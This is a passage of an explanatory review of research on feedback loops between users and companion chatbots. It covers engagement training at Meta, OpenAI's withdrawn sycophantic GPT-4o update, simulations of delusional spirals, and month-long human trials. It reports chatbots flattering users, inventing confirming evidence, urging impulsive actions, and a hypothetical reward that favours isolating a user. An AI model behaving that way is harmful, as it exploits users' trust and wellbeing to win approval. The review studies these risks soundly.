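Later work at Meta confirms that user feedback is easy to game. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, but rarely give one to a clarifying question. Models trained to predict these reactions also relied on shortcuts, such as whether the conversation was a romantic role-play, rather than on the reply itself. The team concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up, and of the user replying within ten minutes, only to help choose training examples.

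This kept some of the noise of real reactions out of the reward, but engagement was still the goal. Meta tested each released version on users for seven days, and seven out of eight raised engagement. The best version raised engagement depth, a measure of how much people used the characters if they used them at all, by 19%. Training on conversations with the latest version gave almost 11% more depth than training on conversations with older ones.

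Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 71% of the time, well above the usual range, and it used far more emojis. But users' depth of engagement fell by 3%, and the team decided to keep this rate below 65% for later versions. Users' dislike can therefore limit escalation when training exaggerates something they notice within a week. It does not protect against growing attachment, which would raise engagement and so pass the test.

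Some habits can grow without any reward from users. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating emojis in earlier turns of the training conversations. Earlier versions of the model wrote many of those turns, so a habit could reinforce itself from one version to the next without any change in the users.

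The targeting of a small minority has not been confirmed in real users. The two Meta teams published averages across users or types of conversation, which could easily hide such targeting.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known public failure of this kind of training is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and soon withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

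The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. In later experiments, a memory profile made many models more agreeable, which suggests that the problem was wider than OpenAI could see at the time.

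The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it based on the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong. Those reactions were a poor check because the company had used the same kind of signal to train the model. If training makes a model better at winning approval, it will score higher on a test that measures approval, whether or not its replies are good for people.

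The episode is strong evidence that a company can unintentionally ship a model that encourages anger and impulsiveness. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The update was also live for only a few days, too short to show whether users and the model would have kept escalating over further rounds of training.

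Users' attachment to a model can also affect whether it stays available, even when attachment plays no part in the training reward. In a lecture on human feedback, Lambert recounts that when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o, protests led it to restore the model for paying users within about a day. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, despite further protests from people who felt attached to it.

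### How far ahead the reward looks

A short-term reward can favour escalation even if everyone at the company would rather avoid it. Suppose Ruth tells her companion that she is suspicious of her sister. A reply that supports her suspicion has a 70% chance of an upvote, and one that questions it has a 50% chance. Training on those immediate votes favours the supportive reply, even if it makes Ruth more suspicious by next month, because the votes don't measure that later effect.

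Counting votes over a longer period can make this better or worse, depending on how Ruth changes. The table gives invented upvote rates for four possibilities. In each, any change in the rate comes after 20 evenings.

| What Wren does, and how Ruth responds | First 20 evenings | Later evenings | Upvotes in 20 evenings | Upvotes in 60 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions her suspicion | 50% | 50% | 10 | 30 |
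| Supports it, and she comes to regret the rift | 70% | 30% | 14 | 26 |
| Supports it, and she comes to depend on the support | 70% | 90% | 14 | 50 |
| Discourages her from seeing friends, and she comes to depend on Wren | 45% | 90% | 9 | 45 |

If Ruth regrets the rift, a reward that covers 60 evenings favours questioning her, while one that covers 20 favours support. If she comes to depend on the support instead, the longer reward favours it even more strongly. The last row, where the companion discourages her from seeing her friends, is the most troubling. Ruth dislikes being discouraged, so a short-term reward would train that behaviour away. A long-term reward would favour the behaviour over honest questioning, because the companion earns more by turning her into someone who upvotes more.

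The risky-action setting in Williams and colleagues' experiment contains a small version of this. The model earned its reward partly by getting users to do something that put them in a better mood for the next rating. The researchers also tried rewards covering up to ten steps of a conversation, because some theorists expect longer horizons to make manipulation worse. They found no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable for this to be a fair test.

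Companies currently seem to optimize mostly for the short term. Meta trains its characters one reply at a time, then chooses between versions based on a week of engagement. A week may be too short for Ruth to regret anything, or for her enjoyment to wear off. After its failed ChatGPT update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

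How a company measures satisfaction will matter a great deal. Retention, the share of users who come back, is easy to count and reflects the loss of users who leave in regret. Chai Research credited its early training on feedback with raising retention by more than 30%. But retention counts a user who stays because she has nobody else to talk to the same as one who stays because she is content. It may also favour the same replies as a short-term reward does. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation may not be causal, because people who enjoy a chatbot are likely both to leave hearts and to return.

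## Do simulated conversations escalate?

The experiments on memory and training kept the user fixed. A simulated conversation can let both parties change, and researchers can run it hundreds of times without putting anyone at risk.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed that users and chatbots strengthen each other's beliefs, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

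To test the idea, the team had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other for ten turns. One copy played an employee whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch, and its prompt set how paranoid the employee was at the start. The other played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The team ran each pairing of starting paranoia level and persona ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

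Paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. The regression coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot (p < 0.001 for both), after allowing for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each party's own earlier paranoia. Even if these coefficients can stand for b and e, they don't show that the loop gain was above one, because the gain also depends on persistence. If both parties were equally persistent, each would have to carry over more than 59% of its extra paranoia from one message to the next for the gain to exceed one.

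The experiment assumed the result of gradual personalization instead of observing it, because Dohnány and colleagues chose the six personas to imitate how a chatbot might plausibly respond after a long relationship. The simulated users are another weakness, since a person may not adopt a chatbot's suspicions as readily as a copy of the same model does. The team considers the results informative about how GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user, but much less informative about human thinking.

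### A user who reasons perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a user who weighs evidence perfectly could still spiral. Their simulation contains no language model. The user is a mathematical rule, and she wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She begins undecided, and each round of conversation has four steps:

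1. The user voices one of the two views at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, even if the bot has to invent it.
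4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The bot's level of sycophancy, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The bot does not try to convince the user of either claim.

A reply that supports a view multiplies the user's odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reply against it divides them by 1.5. Her belief therefore depends only on the number of confirmations minus the number of contradictions. Chandra and colleagues count a catastrophic spiral when a user's odds on a false view reach 99 to 1. Starting from even odds, 11 net confirmations bring her to 86 to 1, and 12 bring her past that threshold, to 130 to 1.

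The simulations included 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. More sycophancy produced more spirals, and even at 10% there were significantly more than with an impartial bot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became certain of the false view and half became certain of the truth, the latter only by luck, since no real evidence had reached them. Early chance matters a great deal in this case. Under the model's probabilities, a user who happens to voice the false view first has a 74% chance of ending up certain of it.

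Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that invents evidence at random, whatever the user has said. This removes the feedback loop but keeps the falsehoods. The table compares four bots that each always follow one rule. The 50% figure is the team's result, and the other figures follow from the probabilities above.

| What the bot reports | Users who reach 99% certainty of the false view within 100 rounds |
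|---|---|
| True evidence, chosen at random | Under 1% |
| The true evidence that best supports the user's last statement | At most 15% |
| Invented evidence, chosen at random | 23% |
| Invented evidence for the user's last statement | 50% |

Falsehoods alone thus account for a little under half of the spirals in the last row, and the loop accounts for the rest.

A user can also reach 99% certainty and later recover. Suppose she is almost sure of the false view, so she voices it nearly every time. Each sycophantic reply moves her one step further from the truth, and each impartial reply moves her back a fifth of a step on average. The two effects balance when one reply in six is sycophantic. Her false certainty sustains itself if the share is higher, and she tends to drift back towards the truth if it is lower.

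### A truthful bot and a warned user

The first remedy that Chandra and colleagues tested was a bot that never invents anything but can still choose which of two true pieces of evidence to report. At least one of the two points towards the false view 64% of the time, so a sycophantic reply moves a convinced user 0.28 steps in the wrong direction on average, instead of a full step. The balance point rises from 17% sycophancy to 42%. Spirals became rarer at every level of sycophancy, but even at 10% they remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot. The team cites an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70% sycophancy for real chatbots, which would be above both balance points.

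The second remedy was to warn the user that the bot might be sycophantic. She started with no idea how often it flattered her and estimated this from how closely its replies followed her own statements. Spirals were much rarer than among unwarned users, but still more common than with an impartial bot when sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the rate of spirals fell because she soon noticed the flattery and stopped learning from the replies. A bot that flatters a warned user only some of the time is more dangerous to her, since its other replies give her a good reason to keep listening.

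Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. When warned users talked to a truthful bot, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot at every level of sycophancy from 20% upwards. The truthful bot did more harm to warned users than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

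They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but that is true only of people who hear about the subject from nobody else. The simulated user has no friends, reads no newspapers and cannot go to a beach to check whether her soulmate turns up. Real people reason worse than she does, but they have other sources of evidence, which may correct their beliefs before 12 net confirmations accumulate.

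### What would personalization add?

This bot has no memory. It responds only to the user's last statement and follows the same rule in every round. A delusional spiral therefore requires a user who remembers the conversation and a bot that agrees, but not continuous personalization.

When a bot flatters in every reply, the user becomes certain a little more slowly if it has no memory, because it endorses her doubts as readily as her convictions. If it remembered the first view she voiced and supported that view in every later round, she would reach 99% certainty in 12 rounds, compared with an average of 17 without memory, and her first remark would always decide which view she became certain of. Half of all users would voice the true view first, so the share who ended up deluded would still be 50%.

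Personalization could matter more for a bot that flatters only some of the time. In tests by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophantic advice from 30% to 75%. If those rates could be used as values of π, the profile would move a truthful bot from below its balance point of 42% to well above it. Personalization could also make each reply more convincing. If Wren learned which arguments persuade Ruth, and each one doubled her odds instead of multiplying them by 1.5, seven net confirmations would be enough. Chandra and colleagues tested neither of these extensions of the model.

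### Longer conversations with language models

Spiral-Bench, released by the AI researcher Sam Paech in 2025, was an early standard test of real chatbots in such conversations. The language model Kimi K2 plays an open-minded, suggestible user in 20-turn conversations, which start from 30 different opening messages. GPT-5 then grades the chatbot's replies for behaviour such as pushback, escalation and reinforcing delusions. In the first results, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

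Such scores may not reflect what users experience. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) reran part of the test in ChatGPT, with research assistants copying each message across by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developers' interface, which most tests use, as it did in ChatGPT. Between August and October 2025, the developers' version of GPT-5 went from showing about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour to roughly the reverse.

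Averages also hid how the conversations developed. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's recommendations peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. A chatbot that behaves like GPT-5 resists more as the user gets worse, which tends to lower the gain. However, Kirgis and colleagues ran only 56 conversations and used temporary chats, so ChatGPT had no memories to use.

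In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) looked for escalation in the simulated users. They used the posting histories of 1,166 Reddit users who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia, unreality or hearing voices, and of similar users who did not. GPT-5-nano imitated each person from five posts and talked to a chatbot for 34 turns. A classifier scored from 0 to 1 how closely the language resembled delusion-related posts. With GPT-5 as the chatbot, the score rose by 0.021 per turn for the first group and fell by 0.013 for the second. Llama and Qwen models gave nearly the same results.

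A steady rise of 0.021 would add about 0.7 over the conversation, which isn't possible with an average score of 0.75 and a maximum of 1, so the rise must have slowed near the top. This fits saturation, but the limit may be in the classifier rather than the belief. The score measures how people write, and someone can write at length about feeling unreal without becoming more convinced of anything.

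The simulated users might also have drifted towards their favourite subjects whatever the chatbot replied. Shimgekar and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the chatbot the user's current score before each reply. GPT-5 became more cautious, and scores for the same kind of user now fell by 0.019 per turn. Changing only the chatbot's side therefore reversed the trend, which is the best evidence from these simulations that the replies were driving the rise.

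More recent chatbots differ widely in how they respond to a user who is getting worse. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each, using 30 fictional users based on 40 real case reports. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The failures depended on how far a model had already accepted the user's premises, not on how much it validated their feelings. A companion may therefore be able to stay warm without strengthening a false belief.

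However, the simulated users in this test could not be calmed. Each one moved from casual chat to thoughts of self-harm or violence on a fixed schedule, for example four turns at each of four levels of distress. The experiment measures how chatbots respond to escalation, and b is zero by design. b is also zero when researchers replay real histories to newer models, as Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did in *DelusionEval*.

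### Attachment and many sessions

Far fewer simulations deal with attachment. Aquilina and colleagues included emotional dependence on the chatbot as one of the three kinds of delusion in their experiment, but the users' dependence was also scripted. *EmoAgent* (2025) describes a test closer to a companion app, in which simulated patients take psychological tests before and after talking to chatbots that play characters. The two tests can show that a patient got worse, but not whether the patient and the chatbot escalated.

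*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) tracks how chatbots' assumptions about the user change turn by turn, using a modified version of Spiral-Bench in which each chatbot also had to state those assumptions. As the conversations went on, all the chatbots increasingly assumed that the user wanted belonging, emotional support and companionship, even without a memory profile. A chatbot that expects a user to want company will probably offer more of it. But the simulated user was told to be suggestible, not lonely, so the test cannot show whether that offer would have made a person more attached.

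Dependence itself rose in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), which simulated students who repeatedly consulted a chatbot. After each exchange, a language model updated five scores for the student, including stress, self-reliance and dependence on AI. In all ten classrooms, students with an affirming chatbot ended up more dependent and less self-reliant than those with the standard one. Part of the rise came from students confiding in the chatbot instead of their friends, much as Ruth spends her evenings with Wren. The simulator also contributed, because dependent students kept sending the same prewritten message about their dependence, and a label describing the student's type influenced the model that updated the scores.

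Simulating months of use is already practical. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) put 1,584 fictional users through 60 sessions each with a chatbot that had a memory system, and ran several versions for a total of 14,256 simulations. The users faced a crisis after session 30, when the chatbot had plenty to remember. The experiment was designed to test whether the chatbot used those memories well, and the users recovered with fixed probabilities. The same design could test for runaway escalation if the users responded to the chatbot's replies and half of them talked to a chatbot whose memory the researchers wiped every night.

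### Do simulated users give in too easily?

What these simulations show about b depends on how well a language model imitates a person. The usual objection is that simulated users are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people given the same tasks, and found that the simulators were excessively cooperative and lacked realistic frustration. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases such as "please", compared with 20% of real users' messages. Such compliance would make simulations overstate the danger of companions, just as blind clicking made them overstate the danger of recommenders.

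Simulated users also stay when people would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the model that the customer it was playing could lose interest hardly helped, because it then also wrote uninterested messages for customers who went on to buy.

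Users could avoid many spirals by leaving. If the user in Chandra and colleagues' model had a 5% chance of quitting after each round, fewer than half would stay for the 17 rounds it takes, on average, to become certain. But Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that real users left slightly more often after a chatbot had challenged them than after it had endorsed their view. If so, quitting protects users least from the companions that flatter them most. Ruth, for example, would be more likely to quit if Wren defended her sister than if it agreed with Ruth.

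Huang's main experiment also complicates the claim that simulated users yield too easily. It used 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back more often than people did, and at the same rate (27.1%) whether the chatbot had challenged or endorsed the belief.

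The simulator reacted to whether the chatbot was right. When a chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken belief, real users objected 12% of the time and the simulator objected 58% of the time, even though it was supposed to hold that belief. One real user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument after the chatbot agreed. The simulator, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong. A simulated user like this would interrupt its own delusional spiral, so experiments that rely on it would make companions look safer than they are.

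The size and direction of the error therefore depend on which model simulates the user. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as well as people did, but they pushed back after 43% and 50% of challenges, roughly twice as often as people. Prompting a model to be suggestible, as Spiral-Bench does, may suppress its habit of correcting mistakes, but it also fixes in advance how easily the simulated user gives in.

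Other simulated users can open up or withdraw as they talk. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents each simulated patient as a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviour and outside events that influence one another. For example, anxiety may make a patient avoid talking about a problem, which isolates the patient and increases the anxiety. Growing trust can make the same patient open up. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed several simulated patients and, on average, rated SimAI's the most authentic. The team has used these patients to find safety failures in long conversations with AI. Nobody has yet checked whether they change over weeks with a companion the way people do.

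A simulator that is right on average could still miss the users who matter most. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots and had GPT-4o simulate each person in the same experiment. These simulated twins ranked the chatbots in much the same order as the people did. But they predicted individual judgements poorly, their conversations developed differently, and they resembled one another far more than the people did. With twins this similar, every simulated conversation could settle even if a few real users' conversations would escalate.

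## What do experiments with people show?

Simulated users can give in too easily or resist too much, so measuring a companion's influence on people requires experiments with people. Researchers can also assign companions at random, which spreads lonely or suspicious people evenly across the groups. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomized experiment with a representative sample of 2,028 British adults. Almost all of them then talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

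### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

All participants talked to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, set to one of five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. The researchers set the level with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to push its replies towards a trait. They multiplied the vector by a dose from −1 to 1, where 1 gave the most relationship-seeking replies, 0 left the model unchanged and −1 made it cold and formal.

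In the month-long experiment, researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate British policy. Half the participants had a chatbot with memory. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. They were not randomly assigned to that group, so comparisons with it are less reliable than those within the month-long experiment.

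The dose stayed the same throughout the trial. In earlier tests, Kirk and colleagues used simulated users to ask the model to behave like a close friend or more like a tool. At doses of 1.5 and −1.5, these requests barely changed its style. A participant who grew attached therefore had little power to make the chatbot warmer. The trial measures something close to b, the companion's influence on the user, with most of e, the user's influence on the companion, removed.

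As the dose of relationship-seeking increased from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on a sycophancy test also rose from 37% to 89%, so sycophancy may explain some of the effects of relationship-seeking.

### Liking less, wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

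To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, by about the same amount.

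The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad participants said they were each Friday that the week's conversations had finished. Distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster at higher doses. But people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, especially a relationship-seeking one. Novelty also fades in human relationships, but a growing sense of being understood can replace it.

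Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. This makes the rise weaker evidence of escalation, because the coming loss could have made people sadder even if their attachment had stopped growing.

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues also told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as after a single session. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking versions but also fairly common with the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

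Participants who had used relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such effect a month later. The people who were saddest about the ending were the most likely to want more, which Kirk and colleagues consider consistent with a self-reinforcing cycle of demand. That link is only a correlation, and the researchers did not track whether participants found another companion.

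Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less, and the remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. They counted any rise or fall, however slight, so 23% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. The difference was one more person for every 11 when the relationship-seeking versions were used for emotional topics and the relationship-avoiding versions for politics.

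### Too much warmth

People liked the chatbot most and became most attached to it at a dose of 0.5. At 1, where it displayed a lot of emotion and claimed experiences it could not have had, they liked it less and became less attached. This would dampen a feedback loop. If Wren grew warmer every week, Ruth would at some point start to draw back.

However, a company that trains its companion on users' approval would tend to stop near the most appealing dose rather than overshoot it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. Because each participant's dose stayed the same from the first day, the trial also could not test whether someone whose companion warmed up gradually would accept a level that would have repelled them at the start.

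Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks neither improved nor worsened people's emotional health or their social health (loneliness and social connection). People were in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but that effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that political conversations may have helped a little while emotional ones had no effect.

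Emotional conversations also produced the clearest growth over time. In the first week, people assigned to them felt 4 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people assigned to discuss politics. By the fourth week that gap was 9 points, and the gap in reliance on the chatbot had grown from 7 to 10 points. This pattern could arise because disclosure and reliance reinforce each other, or because people get used to talking about themselves.

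### What memory changed

In the memory condition, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including the person's preferences, their emotions and any advice the chatbot had given. The researchers added these summaries to the model's instructions and told it to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. The table compares the effects of memory with those of relationship-seeking. Effects are in points on 0–100 scales, except for the two health measures.

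| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding | Memory versus no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No detectable effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | No detectable effect |
| Helpful | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Emotional health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Social health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
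| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Memory therefore changed what people thought the chatbot was, but not how much they enjoyed it. Relationship-seeking may already create some of the sense of personalization that memory is meant to give. Among the versions without memory, people rated the relationship-seeking ones 13 points higher for seeming personalized.

The null result suggests that being remembered is not enough to make a companion more appealing to most adults within a month. The trial had about 1,000 people in each condition, so it would probably have detected a 3-point difference in the ratings.

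It is much weaker evidence against runaway escalation. Liking and wanting moved in opposite directions in this trial, so a null effect on liking does not rule out an effect on wanting. The steering vector also limited what memory could do. A commercial companion that recorded Ruth's fondness for affection could become more affectionate, whereas this one had to stay close to its assigned dose. Participants also could not talk to the chatbot more often as they grew attached, although frequent use is one way to push the loop gain above one.

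Twenty sessions is also a short time for memory to matter. In the earlier example of Ruth and Wren, Ruth's suspicion by then is 13.4 in the pair that runs away and 11.3 in the pair that settles, only about a fifth higher. A fifth of the 7-point effect of relationship-seeking on engagement ratings would be about 1.5 points, too small for the trial to detect reliably.

These results also don't cover belief. A memory profile can make a model more sycophantic, and a user might come to believe a flattering chatbot more without enjoying it more. The participants did weekly persuasion tasks, but Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately.

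### Heavy use and existing companions

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, reports another four-week trial, in which participants could decide how much to use their chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. These assignments changed the conversations but had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

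People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. Although the trial was randomised, this is a correlation, because nobody assigned the amount of use. As with loneliness in the Gallup survey, cause and effect could run either way. If they ran both ways, use and loneliness would form a feedback loop. To test for one, researchers could randomly encourage some people to use a companion more and others less, then measure loneliness and use every week.

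Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it tended to be more dependent. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people carry such perceptions from one chatbot to another. The study surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, 110 of whom then talked weekly for four weeks to a plain chatbot that could read its earlier conversations with the same person. How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. Their perceptions of the two differed at first but began to converge in the third week.

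The averages converged on an existing level, which looks more like settling than runaway escalation, though four conversations are very few. Only 84 people remained in the last week. If people who did not like the new chatbot were more likely to leave, the averages could have converged without anyone changing their mind. Hwang and colleagues also had no comparison group using a chatbot that did not remember them, so it is unclear from the study whether memory contributed.

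### Growing surer without learning

Belief is easier to study in a short experiment because researchers can choose a question with a known answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The 557 participants first saw 2-4-6. They then guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. They completed three rounds of guesses.

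The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by two" might then receive 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. The chatbot's example is true, but it cannot reveal the mistake the way an example like 2-8-14 would.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |
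| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found the rule. People using the unmodified chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses.

As in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even a perfect reasoner could fall into this trap, and Batista and Griffiths prove that such users make no progress on average. Suppose the user has seen some data, d₀, and states a hypothesis at random in proportion to her belief in it. The chatbot draws its next example, d₁, from what that hypothesis predicts. If she mistakes the example for independent evidence, her average belief in any hypothesis h does not change:

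E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

For example, say she gives one rule a 60% chance and its only rival 40%, and the chatbot's example is four times as likely under one rule as under the other. Her belief in the first rule rises to 86% if the example fits that rule better, and falls to 27% if it fits the rival better. Each user's belief changes, usually towards greater certainty, but the average across many such users is still 60%, so as a group they are no closer to the truth.

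The random list comes close to testing what happens when the loop is cut, because a participant's guess could not affect the next example. Confidence fell sharply with the random list, but the random examples also contradicted narrow guesses, which would lower confidence with or without a loop. A cleaner test would show each participant the examples that a chatbot had chosen for someone else with the same first guess. The two participants would then differ only in whether the examples responded to their later guesses.

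The task was also abstract, took about five minutes and had no stakes. With the unmodified chatbot, people's confidence rose by only 5 points, so the larger problem was that they stayed wrong. In the random group, 16% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. These missing ratings may have distorted the difference between the two groups.

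Cheng and colleagues studied a situation much closer to Ruth's quarrel with her sister. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that their experiments, published in *Science* in 2026, showed that sycophantic replies can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. People also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. Batista and Griffiths cite similar work by Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made users' attitudes more extreme and made them more willing to return. Becoming more certain and coming back more often could each raise the loop gain, but these experiments did not follow anyone through repeated rounds of both.

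### A bias that comes back larger

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an algorithm and back to people. In one experiment, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition algorithm trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

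Fifty new people then judged faces, saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own. Before seeing any of the algorithm's answers, they chose "more sad" half the time. By the last of six rounds, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. There was no such rise when other people's answers replaced the algorithm's.

A bias of 3 points became one of 15 points in the algorithm and 11 points in its users. The users' bias was almost four times the original, but this ratio does not measure the loop gain of a user and a companion, because the original bias came from a different group of people and the algorithm did not keep learning from its users. The experiment more closely resembles pooled training. The size of the amplification also depended on inconsistent answers. When Glickman and Sharot trained the algorithm on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias without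 enlarging it.

People's trust in AI also contributed. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time, but only 17% of the time if the researchers had told them that the same algorithm was a person. This supports the idea that a companion that seems authoritative could have a higher b, at least on questions as unclear as the average mood of 12 faces seen for half a second.

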